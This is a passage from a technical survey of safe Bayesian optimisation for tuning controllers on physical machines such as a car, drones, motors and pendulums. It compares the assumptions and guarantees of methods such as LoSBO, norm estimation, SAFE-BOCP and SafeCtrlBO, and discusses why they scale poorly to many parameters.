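The Lipschitz constant is harder to establish, though its meaning is at least clear. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests deriving it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Measurements can prove a value wrong. With $L=2$ and $E=0.1$, scores measured at points 0.4 apart can differ by at most 1.0, so a larger difference means that $L$ or $E$ is too low. But a smaller difference does not confirm the value of $L$, because the function may be steeper where nobody has measured. Fiedler and colleagues reject statistical estimates of the constant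 for hard safety requirements, since the trials needed to make them would also have to be safe.

Scores also tend to change fastest near unsafe settings. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a system that multiplies its state by a constant factor at every step. If the state starts at 1, after 1,000 steps it shrinks to about 0.00004 with a factor of 0.99 and grows to about 21,000 with a factor of 1.01. A score based on the distance from the target therefore drops abruptly where the system becomes unstable, and a Lipschitz constant estimated from well-behaved settings would be far too low there. Tokmak and colleagues consider the constant about as hard to estimate as an RKHS norm.

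### Tuning a car's steering

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, extended LoSBO to several safety measures and tuned the steering controller of an Opel Astra on a closed test track. The controller had three parameters, and each trial was one lap, driven at about 55 kilometres per hour on the straights. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path. On the longest straight, the software imitated a side wind by feeding the controller a false reading that the car was 1 metre off course. The car's turning rate had to stay below 0.2 radians per second while it corrected this error. This second limit excludes controllers that follow the bends closely but oscillate on the straight. The algorithm added a new setting to the safe set only if completed laps certified it for both measures.

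The team scaled each parameter to run from 0 to 1. A Lipschitz constant of 10 for the path deviation then means that the worst deviation differs by at most 10 metres between settings a distance of 1 apart. Someone who knows the car can judge whether that is realistic. With this constant and a noise limit of 0.1 metres, a lap with a worst deviation of 0.5 metres guarantees that settings up to 0.14 away also stay within the path limit.

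For the simulations, Menn and colleagues estimated the constants from a grid of settings and their knowledge of the car. For the real car they relied on expert knowledge and what they had learned from the simulations, so the guarantee there depended on an expert's estimate even though the proof is deterministic. They set the constant for path deviation to 4 when tuning one parameter and 10 when tuning all three. For the turning rate they used 3 in simulation and 1.5 on the car, and halving this constant doubles every certified distance.

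In 15 laps with one parameter, the algorithm improved the score by 70 per cent. The team then started again from a reasonable setting and tuned all three parameters in 13 laps, which improved the score by 28 per cent relative to the new start. None of the 28 laps violated a limit, but by the calculation used for the drone flights, this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 10 per cent per lap. In simulation, neither this algorithm nor SafeOpt violated a limit in any of the 100 runs per test, so the study does not show that the new rule is safer for this task.

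The car could not stop after every lap, so the algorithm had to choose the next setting before the current lap finished. It gave the GP its own prediction as a provisional score for the unfinished lap, but calculated the safe set from completed laps only. In simulations with two or three parameters, this version found better settings than one that waited for each result.

Communication faults also caused some false scores during the track tests, which the team later corrected from its logs. The tests stayed safe, but the theorem does not cover such faults, because a score that is too high by more than $E$ can lead the algorithm to certify an unsafe setting.

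### Estimating the norm during the campaign

Tokmak and colleagues still use the RKHS norm, but their algorithm estimates it. Measured scores give only a lower limit on the norm, so the algorithm also generates random functions to represent how the true function might behave where it hasn't been measured.

Before each trial, the algorithm builds 1,000 functions, each a sum of several hundred kernel bumps. Most of the bumps have random positions and random heights between −1 and 1. The rest sit at the settings already tried, and the algorithm adjusts their heights until the function agrees with the measured scores to within the noise. It computes each function's norm from the formula for sums of bumps, discards some of the largest norms as outliers and takes the largest remaining one as its estimate $B$. A small neural network provides a second estimate and the algorithm uses the larger of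 the two, although the guarantee does not depend on the network. The algorithm then puts this estimate into the usual formula for the confidence width and also uses it in place of the Lipschitz constant.

The scenario approach determines how many simulated norms the computer may discard. Suppose the true norm and the simulated ones come from the same probability distribution. The largest of $m$ simulated norms falls below the top tenth of that distribution only if all $m$ do, which happens with probability $0.9^m$, or less than 1 per cent for 44 draws. We can therefore be 99 per cent confident that the largest of 44 simulated norms is at least as high as the true norm with a probability of 90 per cent. With 1,000 draws, the computer can discard almost 80 of the largest norms and the same statement holds for the largest one left, so a few extreme functions no longer inflate the estimate.

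The 99 per cent refers to the random draw of functions, and the 90 per cent is the probability of covering the true norm. In the experiments, the noise part of the bound could also fail with a probability of 1 per cent, so the theorem guarantees a campaign without unsafe trials with a probability of at least $0.9\times0.99$, or 89.1 per cent. SafeOpt guarantees 99 per cent at the same noise setting if the engineer knows the norm. Raising the probability of covering the true norm to 99 per cent would require more random functions, at least 459 with none discarded.

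One step of the proof looks doubtful without a further argument. The algorithm is meant to keep the smallest estimate found so far. (One printed line keeps the larger one, which must be a slip, because the estimate starts at infinity and would stay there.) If each of two estimates has a 10 per cent chance of being too low, the smaller of them can have a chance of up to 20 per cent. The paper still gives 10 per cent for all trials together. Its proof applies the limit for a fixed trial to the trial where the first failure occurs, which is not fixed in advance.

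Tokmak and colleagues tested the new algorithm on 200 randomly generated functions with norms between 1 and 10, and it underestimated the norm for only 2 of them. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt was too conservative to find the optimum when the assumed norm was 25, and it made unsafe trials when the assumed norm was 1. The new algorithm stayed safe and found the optimum on the same function.

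The team also used six simulated robots and vehicles, including a lunar lander and a four-legged walker. It trained a neural-network policy for each, then changed the simulation, for instance by adding wind, and used the algorithm to tune a constant correction to the policy's actions. The algorithm improved all six policies without an unsafe trial, partly because it also estimated norms for small regions around the settings it had tried. SafeOpt with a small assumed norm often violated the threshold, for instance by crashing the lander. With a large assumed norm, it usually explored very little or stopped early.

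On a real Furuta pendulum, the algorithm tuned two controller gains in 30 trials. Performance improved clearly and no trial was unsafe, but these trials are no stronger evidence of a low failure rate than the 30 drone flights were.

### Does the true function resemble the random ones?

The theorem assumes that the true norm comes from the same distribution as the simulated norms, but the machine's function was not drawn from the computer's random generator. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that they never have access to nature's probability distribution and that their approach is essentially Bayesian. They also argue that guessing a limit on the norm in advance restricts the possible functions too, without using any data.

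The random generator rarely produces functions with large norms. The paper points out that its settings allow norms of up to 500, but a function reaches 500 only if all 500 bumps have full height, the same sign and the same position. Positive and negative bumps usually cancel in part. With heights spread evenly between −1 and 1, the squared norm averages 500/3 before any data arrive, which corresponds to a norm of about 13. If a machine's true norm were 50, the random functions would practically never reach it, and the computer would report a confident estimate that is far too low.

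This also limits what the test with 200 functions can show. All the functions had norms of 10 or less, so the estimates started out conservative. The functions were also sums of kernel bumps, like those in the generator. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe found in 2021 that tests on such sums can miss failures that occur with bumpier functions from the same space.

More data improve the estimate only where the algorithm has measured. Tokmak and colleagues expect the largest norms in unsafe regions, where a safe algorithm collects no data. The method still improves on a fixed number, because measurements that vary more sharply than expected raise the norms of the random functions. An engineer can check that the random functions fit the measured scores, but not that they have the right distribution everywhere else.

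### Noise that a computer can imitate

Norm estimation still requires noise with light tails. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, from December 2025, removes this requirement by applying the scenario approach to a noise model that the engineer supplies. Before each trial, the computer draws many noise values from the model and takes the largest magnitude as the limit $\bar\varepsilon_n$ for that trial. With one unknown function and the settings used in the paper, it needs 71 draws for the first trial and 171 for the two-hundredth, because the required confidence becomes stricter as the campaign continues. The confidence width is approximately

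$$\beta_n\approx B+\frac{1}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\bar\varepsilon_1^2+\dots+\bar\varepsilon_n^2}\,.$$

In one test, the noise had heavier tails than the standard proofs allow, and its scale was a fifth of the setting's value. A conventional safe algorithm made an unsafe trial, while the new one explored more cautiously and stayed safe. However, the conventional algorithm assumed a noise level of 0.00001, so the test shows the effect of a badly wrong noise level but does not show how the new bound compares with a sensible guess. When the noise was small and evenly bounded, the two methods performed about equally well.

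Engineers can check a noise model by repeating safe trials, but only at the settings used in those trials. In the heavy-tailed test, the noise at a setting of 0.1 was a tenth as large as at a setting of 1, so a model based on the smaller setting would have greatly underestimated the noise at the larger one.

The formula still contains the RKHS norm, which every experiment in the paper set to 1. This was correct for the artificial functions, which the team had scaled to have that norm, but it was an assumption for the simulated robot arm. None of the arm's 200 trials was unsafe.

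The formula sums the squared noise bounds, so $\beta_n$ grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. As a result, $\beta_n^2\gamma_n$ grows at least as fast as $n$ and the budget $n^*$ may be infinite, although the paper treats $\sqrt{n}$ growth in $\beta_n$ as slow enough for the search to finish. The guarantee of near-optimal performance may therefore never take effect, but the safety proof is unaffected.

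### Bounds made of random functions

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (April 2026) presents a method that needs neither a norm nor a Lipschitz constant. The engineer describes the unknown function as a randomly weighted sum of chosen shapes, called basis functions. The computer draws many such functions and changes each one's weights as little as possible to fit the measured scores minus randomly drawn noise. At every setting, the lowest and highest values among all the functions become the lower and upper bounds.

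The shapes can include steps, so this method can represent a score that drops suddenly, for instance when a joint hits its end stop. Such a function has no Lipschitz constant and, for common kernels, no finite norm.

The bounds must hold at every setting on the grid, so the basic theorem requires more random functions for a larger grid. For a 90 per cent probability and 99 per cent confidence, the 41 settings of the one-gain example require slightly more than 1,000 functions, and a two-gain grid of 1,681 settings requires about 35,000. The theorem's failure probability applies to the bounds at each trial, not to the whole campaign.

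As with norm estimation, the true function has to come from the same distribution as the random ones, here after the data have arrived. The paper notes that its distribution generally differs from the one Bayes' rule would give, and treats the choice as a modelling assumption. The difference can matter when the noise is large. Suppose there is only one setting, its true score has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise has the same standard deviation. If the measured score is 2, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 7.9 per cent that the true score is below 0. The method's random values equal 2 minus a fresh noise draw, and only 2.3 per cent of them are below 0. With a tenth of the noise, the two calculations almost agree.

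An engineer can plot some of the random functions and judge whether they look like score curves from similar machines, which is easier than judging a norm. But the bounds depend on the most extreme of a thousand functions, and experience is little help in judging such rare cases. The team used the method to tune the controller of a Furuta pendulum. After 20 trials, the controller performed considerably better than the initial one, and no trial had violated a limit. Twenty trials without a violation are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent.

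### Permitting some failures

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, no longer try to prevent every unsafe trial. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, makes no assumption about the smoothness of the safety measure. The engineer instead chooses a tolerated rate $\alpha$, which must be greater than zero, and the $N$ trials of a campaign have to satisfy

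$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}e_n\le\alpha,\qquad e_n=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } f(a_n)<h,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and 50 trials, up to five trials may be unsafe.

An algorithm that can measure safety exactly can keep to a limit of five failures without any smoothness assumption. It counts its failures and, after the fifth, returns to the initial safe set for the rest of the campaign. But this strategy might use up its five failures in the first five trials and learn little from them.

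Online conformal prediction, the statistical technique behind SAFE-BOCP, adjusts uncertainty intervals according to how reliable earlier ones have been. In its common form, the algorithm keeps a level of caution $q_n$ and updates it with a step size $s$:

$$q_{n+1}=q_n+s\,(e_n-\alpha).$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, one unsafe trial raises the caution by as much as nine safe trials lower it. Adding up the updates gives

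$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}e_n=\alpha+\frac{q_{N+1}-q_1}{sN}.$$

If the caution has an upper limit, the rate of unsafe trials can exceed $\alpha$ only by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. In safe Bayesian optimisation, more caution means wider intervals and a smaller safe set. Caution stops rising once only the initial safe set remains, because trials there never fail. This bound holds even if the GP is completely wrong about the function, though a bad GP will find worse settings.

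If the safety measurements are noisy, the algorithm cannot count its failures exactly. Zhang and colleagues therefore guarantee only with a chosen probability that failures stay within the tolerated rate, and the engineer must supply a limit on how often the noise exceeds a given size. To compensate, the algorithm acts more cautiously than it would with exact measurements.

A tolerated failure rate makes sense when each failure costs about the same and the machine can carry on afterwards, as when a failed test run ends in a harmless automatic stop, but not when the first failure can destroy the machine or injure someone. The rate also ignores severity, so missing the threshold slightly counts as much as a violent crash. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a drug company that wants to limit how many of the molecules it tests on patients have side effects. A rate may be suitable for mild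 side effects such as headaches, but not for fatal ones.

### What each method asks the user to know

An engineer can safely test only the assumptions about noise in the table below, and only at settings already known to be safe. Every assumption about the function also concerns settings that nobody has tried, so safe trials can refute it but never confirm it. A Lipschitz constant at least describes the machine, so an expert can dispute it. All the methods also need an initial safe set.

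| Method | About the function | About the noise | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with a valid width | A kernel and a limit on the RKHS norm; in the original version also a Lipschitz constant | Light tails and a known noise level | No unsafe trial, with a chosen probability |
| LoSBO | A Lipschitz constant | The largest possible error | No unsafe trial, with certainty |
| Norm estimated from data | A kernel, and random functions whose norms have the same distribution as the true norm | Light tails and a known noise level | No unsafe trial, with a stated probability of 89.1 per cent in the experiments |
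| Scenario limits on noise | A kernel and the RKHS norm | A model that a computer can sample | No unsafe trial, with high probability |
| Function-based bounds | A random model with the same distribution as the true function | A model that a computer can sample | Valid bounds at each trial, with high probability |
| SAFE-BOCP | Nothing | Nothing if measurements are exact; otherwise a limit on how often large errors occur | At most a chosen share of unsafe trials; with noise, only with a chosen probability |

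## Why does safe Bayesian optimisation struggle with many parameters?

The drone experiments tuned two controller parameters at a time and the car experiments tuned at most three, but many controllers have more. An electric motor often has one control loop for its speed and two for its currents, each with two gains. *Robotic Control Optimization Through Kernel Selection in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tunes nine gains of a simulated drone.

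Every added parameter makes safe Bayesian optimisation harder. The grid of candidate settings grows exponentially with the number of parameters, as does the work of finding potential expanders, so computing time increases. The method also needs more trials on the machine, because each safe trial certifies a smaller share of the search space and because the information gain rises, which widens the confidence intervals.

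### Too many candidate settings

SafeOpt calculates its bounds at every setting on a grid. With 41 values per gain, as in the one-gain example, four gains make 2.8 million settings and six make 4.75 billion.

An engineer can keep the total manageable by allowing fewer values per gain, but neighbouring settings may then lie too far apart. In the one-gain example, the first trial certifies every setting within a distance of 0.4. On a grid with a spacing of 0.5, it would certify no new settings, and the search would end after one trial.

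Tokmak and colleagues ran into this problem in two simulations. They tuned six parameters for a two-legged runner on a grid with eight values per parameter, and eight parameters for a four-legged walker on a grid with only five values per parameter. These grids are coarse but still contain 262,144 and 390,625 settings. With the team's default kernel, the scores of neighbouring settings have a correlation of 0.29 on the first grid and 0.07 on the second, so a trial gives little information about even the nearest untried setting. SafeOpt hardly explored in either simulation, although the team had given it a small RKHS norm, which made it explore too aggressively on other tasks.

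### Finding the expanders

To find potential expanders, the computer may have to check every certified setting against every uncertified one. If half the settings are certified, there are about 700,000 pairs for two gains and two trillion for four. The computer also has to recalculate the GP for each certified setting it checks, which takes longer as data accumulate.

Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, measured the effect on an industrial motion stage, a machine that positions parts with sub-micrometre precision. They tuned four gains and treated the length of the movement as a fifth input. With a grid, SafeOpt took about 10 seconds per iteration at first and up to 20 minutes later. The team stopped the run after 50 iterations and about four hours. The search for expanders took most of that time.

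Their alternative replaces the grid with a numerical solver, which searches the continuous space for the setting with the widest confidence interval among those that meet the conditions for a potential maximiser or expander. It checks for expansion only at the settings it visits. It completed 100 iterations in 37 minutes. The position error with its gains was about a sixth of that with the grid version's gains, and less than half of that with the manufacturer's automatic tuner, which needed only two minutes.

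Any setting the solver proposes must satisfy the GP's safety bounds, but the solver can miss useful settings. In a simulation with three gains, the final safe set covered 31 per cent of the search space when the solver chose its starting points from 100 sampled settings, but only 0.3 per cent when it chose from 700. The larger sample contained points closer to the initial safe set, and the solver stayed near them. In another run, a poor random sample ended the search after two iterations with the cost function at 20, whereas the other runs reduced it to about 5.7.

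An older method, from 2017, avoids the grid by using a particle swarm. It moves a group of candidate settings through the search space, pulling each one towards the best positions found so far. Zagorowska and colleagues object that swarms are heuristic and need tuning to work well. As with the solver, the GP still determines which settings are safe, but a swarm can miss an expander, so SafeOpt's guarantee of exploring the whole safely reachable region no longer holds.

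SafeCtrlBO, the algorithm in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), skips the expander test. While enlarging the safe set, it runs the most uncertain of the certified settings whose lower bound is barely above the safety threshold. With six gains, this shortened an iteration from about 48 to 28 seconds.

The shortcut relies on uncertainty increasing steadily from the tried settings out to the edge of the safe set. This is true after a single noise-free trial. After several trials, a line from one tried setting to the edge may pass close to another tried setting, where the uncertainty dips. The algorithm may then try edge settings whose results cannot certify any new ones, although it still runs only certified settings. In tests on functions of two, six and ten variables, the shortcut performed no worse than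 a full expander search.

### How little one safe trial certifies

Faster computation does not reduce the number of trials. Suppose that each parameter runs from 0 to 1 and that a trial in the middle of the search space certifies everything within a distance of 0.4. That trial certifies 80 per cent of the search space with one parameter, about 50 per cent with two, 2 per cent with six and 0.03 per cent with ten. The share shrinks because most of a high-dimensional cube lies far from its centre. With ten parameters, the corners are almost 1.6 away.

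The certified distance may also shrink. If the score can change by up to 2 per unit of each gain, it can change by up to $2\sqrt 6\approx4.9$ per unit of distance when six gains change together. A lower bound that is 0.8 above the threshold then certifies a radius of 0.16 instead of 0.4, and a ball of that smaller radius fills only 0.01 per cent of the six-dimensional cube. The engineers who tuned the car likewise used a higher Lipschitz constant for path deviation with three parameters than with one.

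However, a search can find the best setting without filling the whole cube. Opposite corners of the six-dimensional cube are 2.45 apart, so if the margin above the threshold stayed at 0.8, a search moving in the right direction could get from one to the other in about 15 steps of 0.16. Several remedies therefore restrict where the algorithm looks instead of mapping the entire safe set.

LineBO, a method from 2019, searches along one line at a time. It draws a line through a safe setting, runs safe Bayesian optimisation along it, and then repeats this with a new line through the best setting found. The line can follow a single gain, a random direction or an estimated direction of improvement. Each line needs only a few dozen candidate settings, however many parameters there are.

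Searching along one line at a time has the disadvantage of requiring many lines. If performance improves only when two gains change together, a search that varies one gain at a time has to approach the optimum in many small alternating steps. According to Wang and colleagues, studies of such line searches often use 400 to 1,000 trials. Zheng and colleagues warn that the hundreds of trials LineBO usually needs can cause severe wear on a real machine.

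Tokmak and colleagues instead search in small cubes around the settings already tried. Each cube has its own grid, so the same number of candidates lies much closer together. For the two-legged runner, the smallest cubes were 0.05 wide, which made the grid 20 times finer than one over the whole search space. (The paper gives a factor of 200, which does not match its own cube sizes.)

Each cube also has its own RKHS norm, which the algorithm estimates with its random functions. A steep slope anywhere in the search space raises the norm of the whole function, which widens the confidence intervals everywhere. Within a cube where the score varies gently, the norm can be much smaller, so the algorithm can certify more parameter settings as safe. These changes let the algorithm improve the runner and the walker, where SafeOpt had hardly explored, but its hardware test tuned only two controller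 gains.

The local version needs more assumptions, because the random functions have to be realistic in every cube. The proof covers each cube separately, but with ten cubes around each tried setting, a campaign of 30 trials involves about 300 cubes, and the algorithm always picks the most uncertain candidate from all of them. If each norm estimate has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails during the campaign may be much higher.

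LoS-GP-UCB, which Fiedler and colleagues developed from LoSBO for moderately high-dimensional problems, also works without a grid. In LoSBO, a trial with score $y_n$ certifies that all settings within a ball of radius $(y_n-E-h)/L$ around the tried setting are safe. Whatever the number of parameters, a computer can check whether a candidate lies in one of these balls by measuring its distance to each tried setting. An upper-confidence rule chooses the next trial from within the balls. LoSBO's safety proof still applies, but the algorithm can get stuck at a local optimum because it doesn't deliberately search for expanders. The safe set is still a collection of small balls.

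### Why the confidence intervals widen

The information gain $\gamma_n$ increases with the number of parameters because a larger space has room for more trials whose information does not overlap. Suppose each parameter lies between 0 and 1, the kernel is the smooth one from the pendulum example with a length scale of 0.5, and the noise variance is 0.01. With one parameter, 64 evenly spaced trials yield about 12 units of information in total, because most of them add little to what neighbouring trials provide. With six parameters, one trial at each of the cube's 64 corners yields 146 units, or 2.28 per trial, which is almost as much as the 2.31 from the first trial.

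This affects safety by widening the confidence intervals. With an RKHS norm of 1 and $\delta=0.05$, the formula of Fiedler and colleagues gives β = 6.5 for the 64 trials on one parameter and β = 18.3 for the 64 corners. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 and the algorithm measures a score of 0.9 at a new setting far from all the others. It would need three such measurements to certify even that setting with β = 6.5, and 21 with β = 18.3. A cautious search keeps its trials closer together than the corners of a cube, so its β would be lower. But SafeOpt's budget $n^*$ depends on the largest information gain possible for any placement of the trials.

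For a smooth kernel that treats all $D$ parameters together, the known upper bound on $\gamma_n$ grows like $(\ln n)^{D+1}$. Additive kernels, the main idea of SafeCtrlBO, reduce the exponent. In the simplest case, the score is a sum of functions that each depend on only one parameter,

$$f(a)=f_1(a_1)+f_2(a_2)+\dots+f_D(a_D),$$

and the kernel is a sum of one-parameter kernels,

$$k(a,a')=\sum_{j=1}^{D}\sigma_f^2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(a_j-a_j')^2}{2\ell_j^2}\Big).$$

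Here $\sigma_f$ sets the typical size of each component. The bound on the information gain then grows like $D(\ln n)^2$. A trial is also informative about distant settings that share a parameter value with it. For example, if two settings of a six-gain controller share one gain and differ by 1 in each of the other five, then with a length scale of 0.5 their scores have a correlation of 0.00005 under the ordinary kernel and 0.28 under the additive one.

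An additive model is reliable only if the parameters act separately. Suppose a controller scores 0.5 at its current gains and 0.6 when the engineer raises either of two gains. The simplest additive model predicts 0.7 for raising both. But two control loops can be stable when either gain is raised alone and unstable when both are raised, so the true score could be −1. An additive function cannot represent this interaction, so the true function has no finite norm in the additive model's function space, and the safety bounds can fail far from the data. Because the algorithm relies on additivity to certify distant settings, it could certify a dangerous one as safe.

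An engineer can add terms for pairs of parameters, triples and so on. Six parameters give 15 pairs and 63 terms in all. Wang and colleagues included all 63 for their motor because its control loops influence each other. They acknowledge that this weakens the theoretical advantage and slows the computation. Zheng and colleagues consider the full additive method hard to use on hardware when there are more than six parameters. For their drone, which has nine gains, they therefore use an initial sample of trials spread across the search space to select the most relevant terms. On a real drone, those initial trials would also have to be safe.

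### A budget of a million trials

Wang and colleagues calculate a number of trials that is sufficient for exploring the safely reachable region with the simplest additive kernel. Let $L_j$ be the width of this region along parameter $j$ (not a Lipschitz constant), and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest standard deviation that may remain at any setting, apart from the effect of noise at the tried settings. The number of trials is then

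$$n=m_1\,m_2\cdots m_D,\qquad m_j=\left\lceil\sqrt D\cdot\frac{L_j}{\ell_j}\cdot\frac{\sigma_f}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The product counts the boxes needed to cover the region when every setting in a box is close enough to a trial in the same box.

With $\sigma_f=1$, $L_j=1$, $\ell_j=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the formula gives 4 trials for one parameter. For two parameters, each factor is $4\sqrt2\approx5.7$, which rounds up to 6, so the formula gives 36 trials. For six, each factor is $4\sqrt6\approx9.8$, which rounds up to 10, so it gives 1,000,000. This is a loose requirement, since with β = 2 a standard deviation of 0.5 still leaves an interval 2 units wide.

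These trial counts are sufficient but not necessary. The proof uses only the nearest trial to each setting, which wastes most of the data when the function is additive. If the function is a sum of six one-parameter functions, its values everywhere follow from its values on six lines through a single setting, each line varying a different parameter. Ten trials on each line and one at the common setting make 61 trials. Without noise, the same distance argument shows that these 61 trials reach the accuracy that the theorem guarantees after a million.

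| Parameters | Sufficient trials by the formula | Sufficient for an additive function, with trials along lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 36 | 13 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 61 |
| 10 | 138 billion | 131 |

Both columns assume that the algorithm can test whatever settings the calculation requires, but a safe search must certify those settings first. The second column also assumes that the function is additive, so a single strong interaction between two gains would invalidate it.

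In practice, SafeCtrlBO uses far fewer trials than the formula requires. On test functions with six and ten variables, it stopped enlarging the safe set after 50 trials and spent the next 150 searching for the best setting. It was competitive with the other safe methods, and the additive kernel improved its performance on both functions.

None of the safe methods went below the threshold in these tests, with 100 runs for each function. DuMBO, an ordinary Bayesian optimisation method for many parameters that ignores safety, found better settings than all the safe methods, but 7 per cent of its trials were unsafe with two variables, 19 per cent with six and 63 per cent with ten. The three functions also differ in other ways, so the increase is not due to the number of variables alone. Still, the results show that an unrestricted search may rarely stay within the limits when the safe region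 is a small part of the space.

### A motor with six gains

Wang and colleagues then tuned all six gains of a real electric motor at once. The score rewarded reaching the target speed quickly, with little overshoot and a small remaining error. SafeCtrlBO and two swarm methods monitored three thresholds: a minimum score, a maximum remaining speed error and a limit on the energy of the control signal, which protects the motor from excessive current. The three versions of LineBO could monitor only the minimum score. The team ran each method five times, with 100 trials per run.

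| Method | Best score (initially 11.7) | Violations in 500 trials | Thresholds monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCtrlBO | 28.8 | 39 | 3 |
| StageOpt with a swarm | 23.7 | 61 | 3 |
| SafeOpt with a swarm | 21.4 | 39 | 3 |
| LineBO, three versions | 12.2 to 14.7 | 1, 4 and 5 | 1 |

SafeCtrlBO improved fastest and found the best controller, which reduced the overshoot from 11.8 to about 1 radian per second. (The printed scores do not match what the paper's formula gives for its response data, but SafeCtrlBO ranks first either way.) LineBO barely improved on the initial controller within 100 trials. Its low violation counts are not comparable with the others because it checked only one threshold.

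Wang and colleagues report that most of SafeCtrlBO's violations involved the minimum score and a few involved the speed error, while the energy limit held. They regard the score and speed-error thresholds as soft because a slow response does not damage a motor. But the safety theorem covers every monitored threshold, and under it a whole campaign will probably pass without any violations. SafeCtrlBO had about eight per run, so the confidence intervals in this experiment were too narrow for the guarantee to apply. The result supports SafeCtrlBO as an efficient way to tune a machine that has other protection against damage. For safety-critical machines, Wang and colleagues recommend emergency shutdowns and similar safeguards.

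### Why thousands of parameters are possible without safety

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation can now handle far more parameters than the safe version. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple linear model, which predicts the score as a weighted sum of its inputs. Because the predicted optimum of a plain linear model always lies on the edge of the search space, the paper first maps the settings onto a sphere. On problems with 60 to 6,392 parameters and a budget of 1,000 trials, this model matched the best existing methods.

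Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026) reported a similar benefit from a simpler model in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*. A GP usually has a separate length scale for each parameter, all estimated from the data. They replaced these with a single shared length scale and often found better settings on problems with 100 to 6,392 parameters. The shared length scale helped even on artificial functions whose true length scales differed between parameters, but it lost its advantage when those length scales could differ by a factor of almost 200.

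These methods succeed because an ordinary optimiser needs only a good search direction. Suppose the score changes along some direction as $0.9+0.5t-2t^2$, where $t$ is the distance from the current setting. A linear model fitted near the current setting predicts $0.9+0.5t$. This gives the right direction, and a step of 0.1 raises the score to 0.93. At a distance of 1, the model predicts 1.4, but the true score is −0.6. An ordinary optimiser that tries this setting wastes one trial and corrects its model. If the safety threshold is 0, a safe optimiser that tries it has violated the safety constraint.

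Doumont and colleagues found this difference between search and prediction when they fitted models to 400 settings and tested them on 100 others. The linear models generally predicted worse than a standard GP on settings scattered over the whole search space, but about as well on the next 100 settings that the optimiser had chosen. The team cautiously suggests that this may be because the optimiser moves locally, and almost any smooth function is close to linear over a small region. Predicting well where the optimiser searches is not enough for a safety certificate, because the lower bound must be valid at every setting that the algorithm might certify, including those where the model predicts badly.

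The usual way of making the bounds valid also doesn't work here. The RKHS of a linear kernel contains only linear functions, so a curved safety measure has no finite norm, and no confidence width from the formula is large enough. Mapping the settings onto a sphere adds only one dimension to the model and does not solve this problem.

A shared length scale can cause an unsafe trial in a different way. If a machine reacts much more sharply to one gain than to the others, a length scale that suits most gains is too long for the sensitive one. This makes the intervals too narrow, as in the earlier tests of SafeOpt.

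Estimating a separate length scale for each gain is not a safe alternative when data are scarce. Tang and colleagues prove that, for common kernels, the data constrain the length scales only through the distances between pairs of tried settings. Ten trials form 45 pairs, so with more than 45 parameters, some different combinations of length scales will always fit the ten scores equally well but give different predictions and uncertainties at untried settings. The wrong combination leads to a less useful trial in ordinary Bayesian optimisation, but it can lead SafeOpt to certify a dangerous trial as safe.

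In LoSBO and LoS-GP-UCB, the safe set follows only from the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit, so an engineer could choose trials with a linear model instead of the GP without weakening the safety proof. The certified steps would still be short. With 1,000 parameters, a slope of up to 2 per unit of each parameter and a constant margin of 0.8, a trial certifies a radius of about 0.013. Moving between opposite corners of the search space would then take 2,500 trials even if every step went in the right direction, compared with 15 trials for six parameters. The number of trials for a direct route therefore grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas the number needed to map the whole space can grow exponentially.

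## How can a learner explore without losing stability?

Lyapunov-based learning checks safety at each state, so adding controller parameters does not enlarge the space it has to check. This allowed Berkenkamp and colleagues to train a neural-network policy with more than 1,100 weights in 2017, on a pendulum whose state has only two components. Their algorithm first improves the policy. It then uses bounds on the Lyapunov function's next value to find the largest level set on which the function must decrease under the new policy, and tries an action that keeps the system inside that set. Each measurement makes the model more accurate, and the cycle repeats.

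### A rough model and a learned correction

The algorithm splits the dynamics into two parts:

$$x_{t+1}=F(x_t,u_t)=h(x_t,u_t)+g(x_t,u_t).$$

The engineer supplies $h$, for instance a textbook model of a pendulum without friction. The unknown part $g$ is this model's error. A GP learns $g$ from the differences between the measured next states and those that $h$ predicts. After $n$ measurements, the corrected model gives a predicted next state $\mu_n(x,u)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_n(x,u)$, which is summed over the state's components.

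The safety theorems have five premises:

- The system is deterministic. The functions $h$ and $g$ have known Lipschitz constants, which add up to $L_F$.
- Every policy that the algorithm considers has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_\pi$.
- The model is well calibrated. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true next state lies within $\beta_n\sigma_n(x,u)$ of the prediction for all states, all actions and all $n$ at once.
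- The engineer supplies a smooth Lyapunov function $V$ with Lipschitz constant $L_V$. It has no flat spots away from the target, so each level set is in one piece.
- An initial policy $\pi_0$ makes the system converge to the target from every state of some small set around it.

Since $V$ changes by at most $L_V$ per unit of distance, its value after the next step cannot exceed

$$U_n(x,u)=V\big(\mu_{n-1}(x,u)\big)+L_V\,\beta_n\,\sigma_{n-1}(x,u),$$

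as long as the model's bounds hold. The theoretical version of the algorithm also intersects each interval with the earlier ones, as SafeOpt does, so this upper bound never rises.

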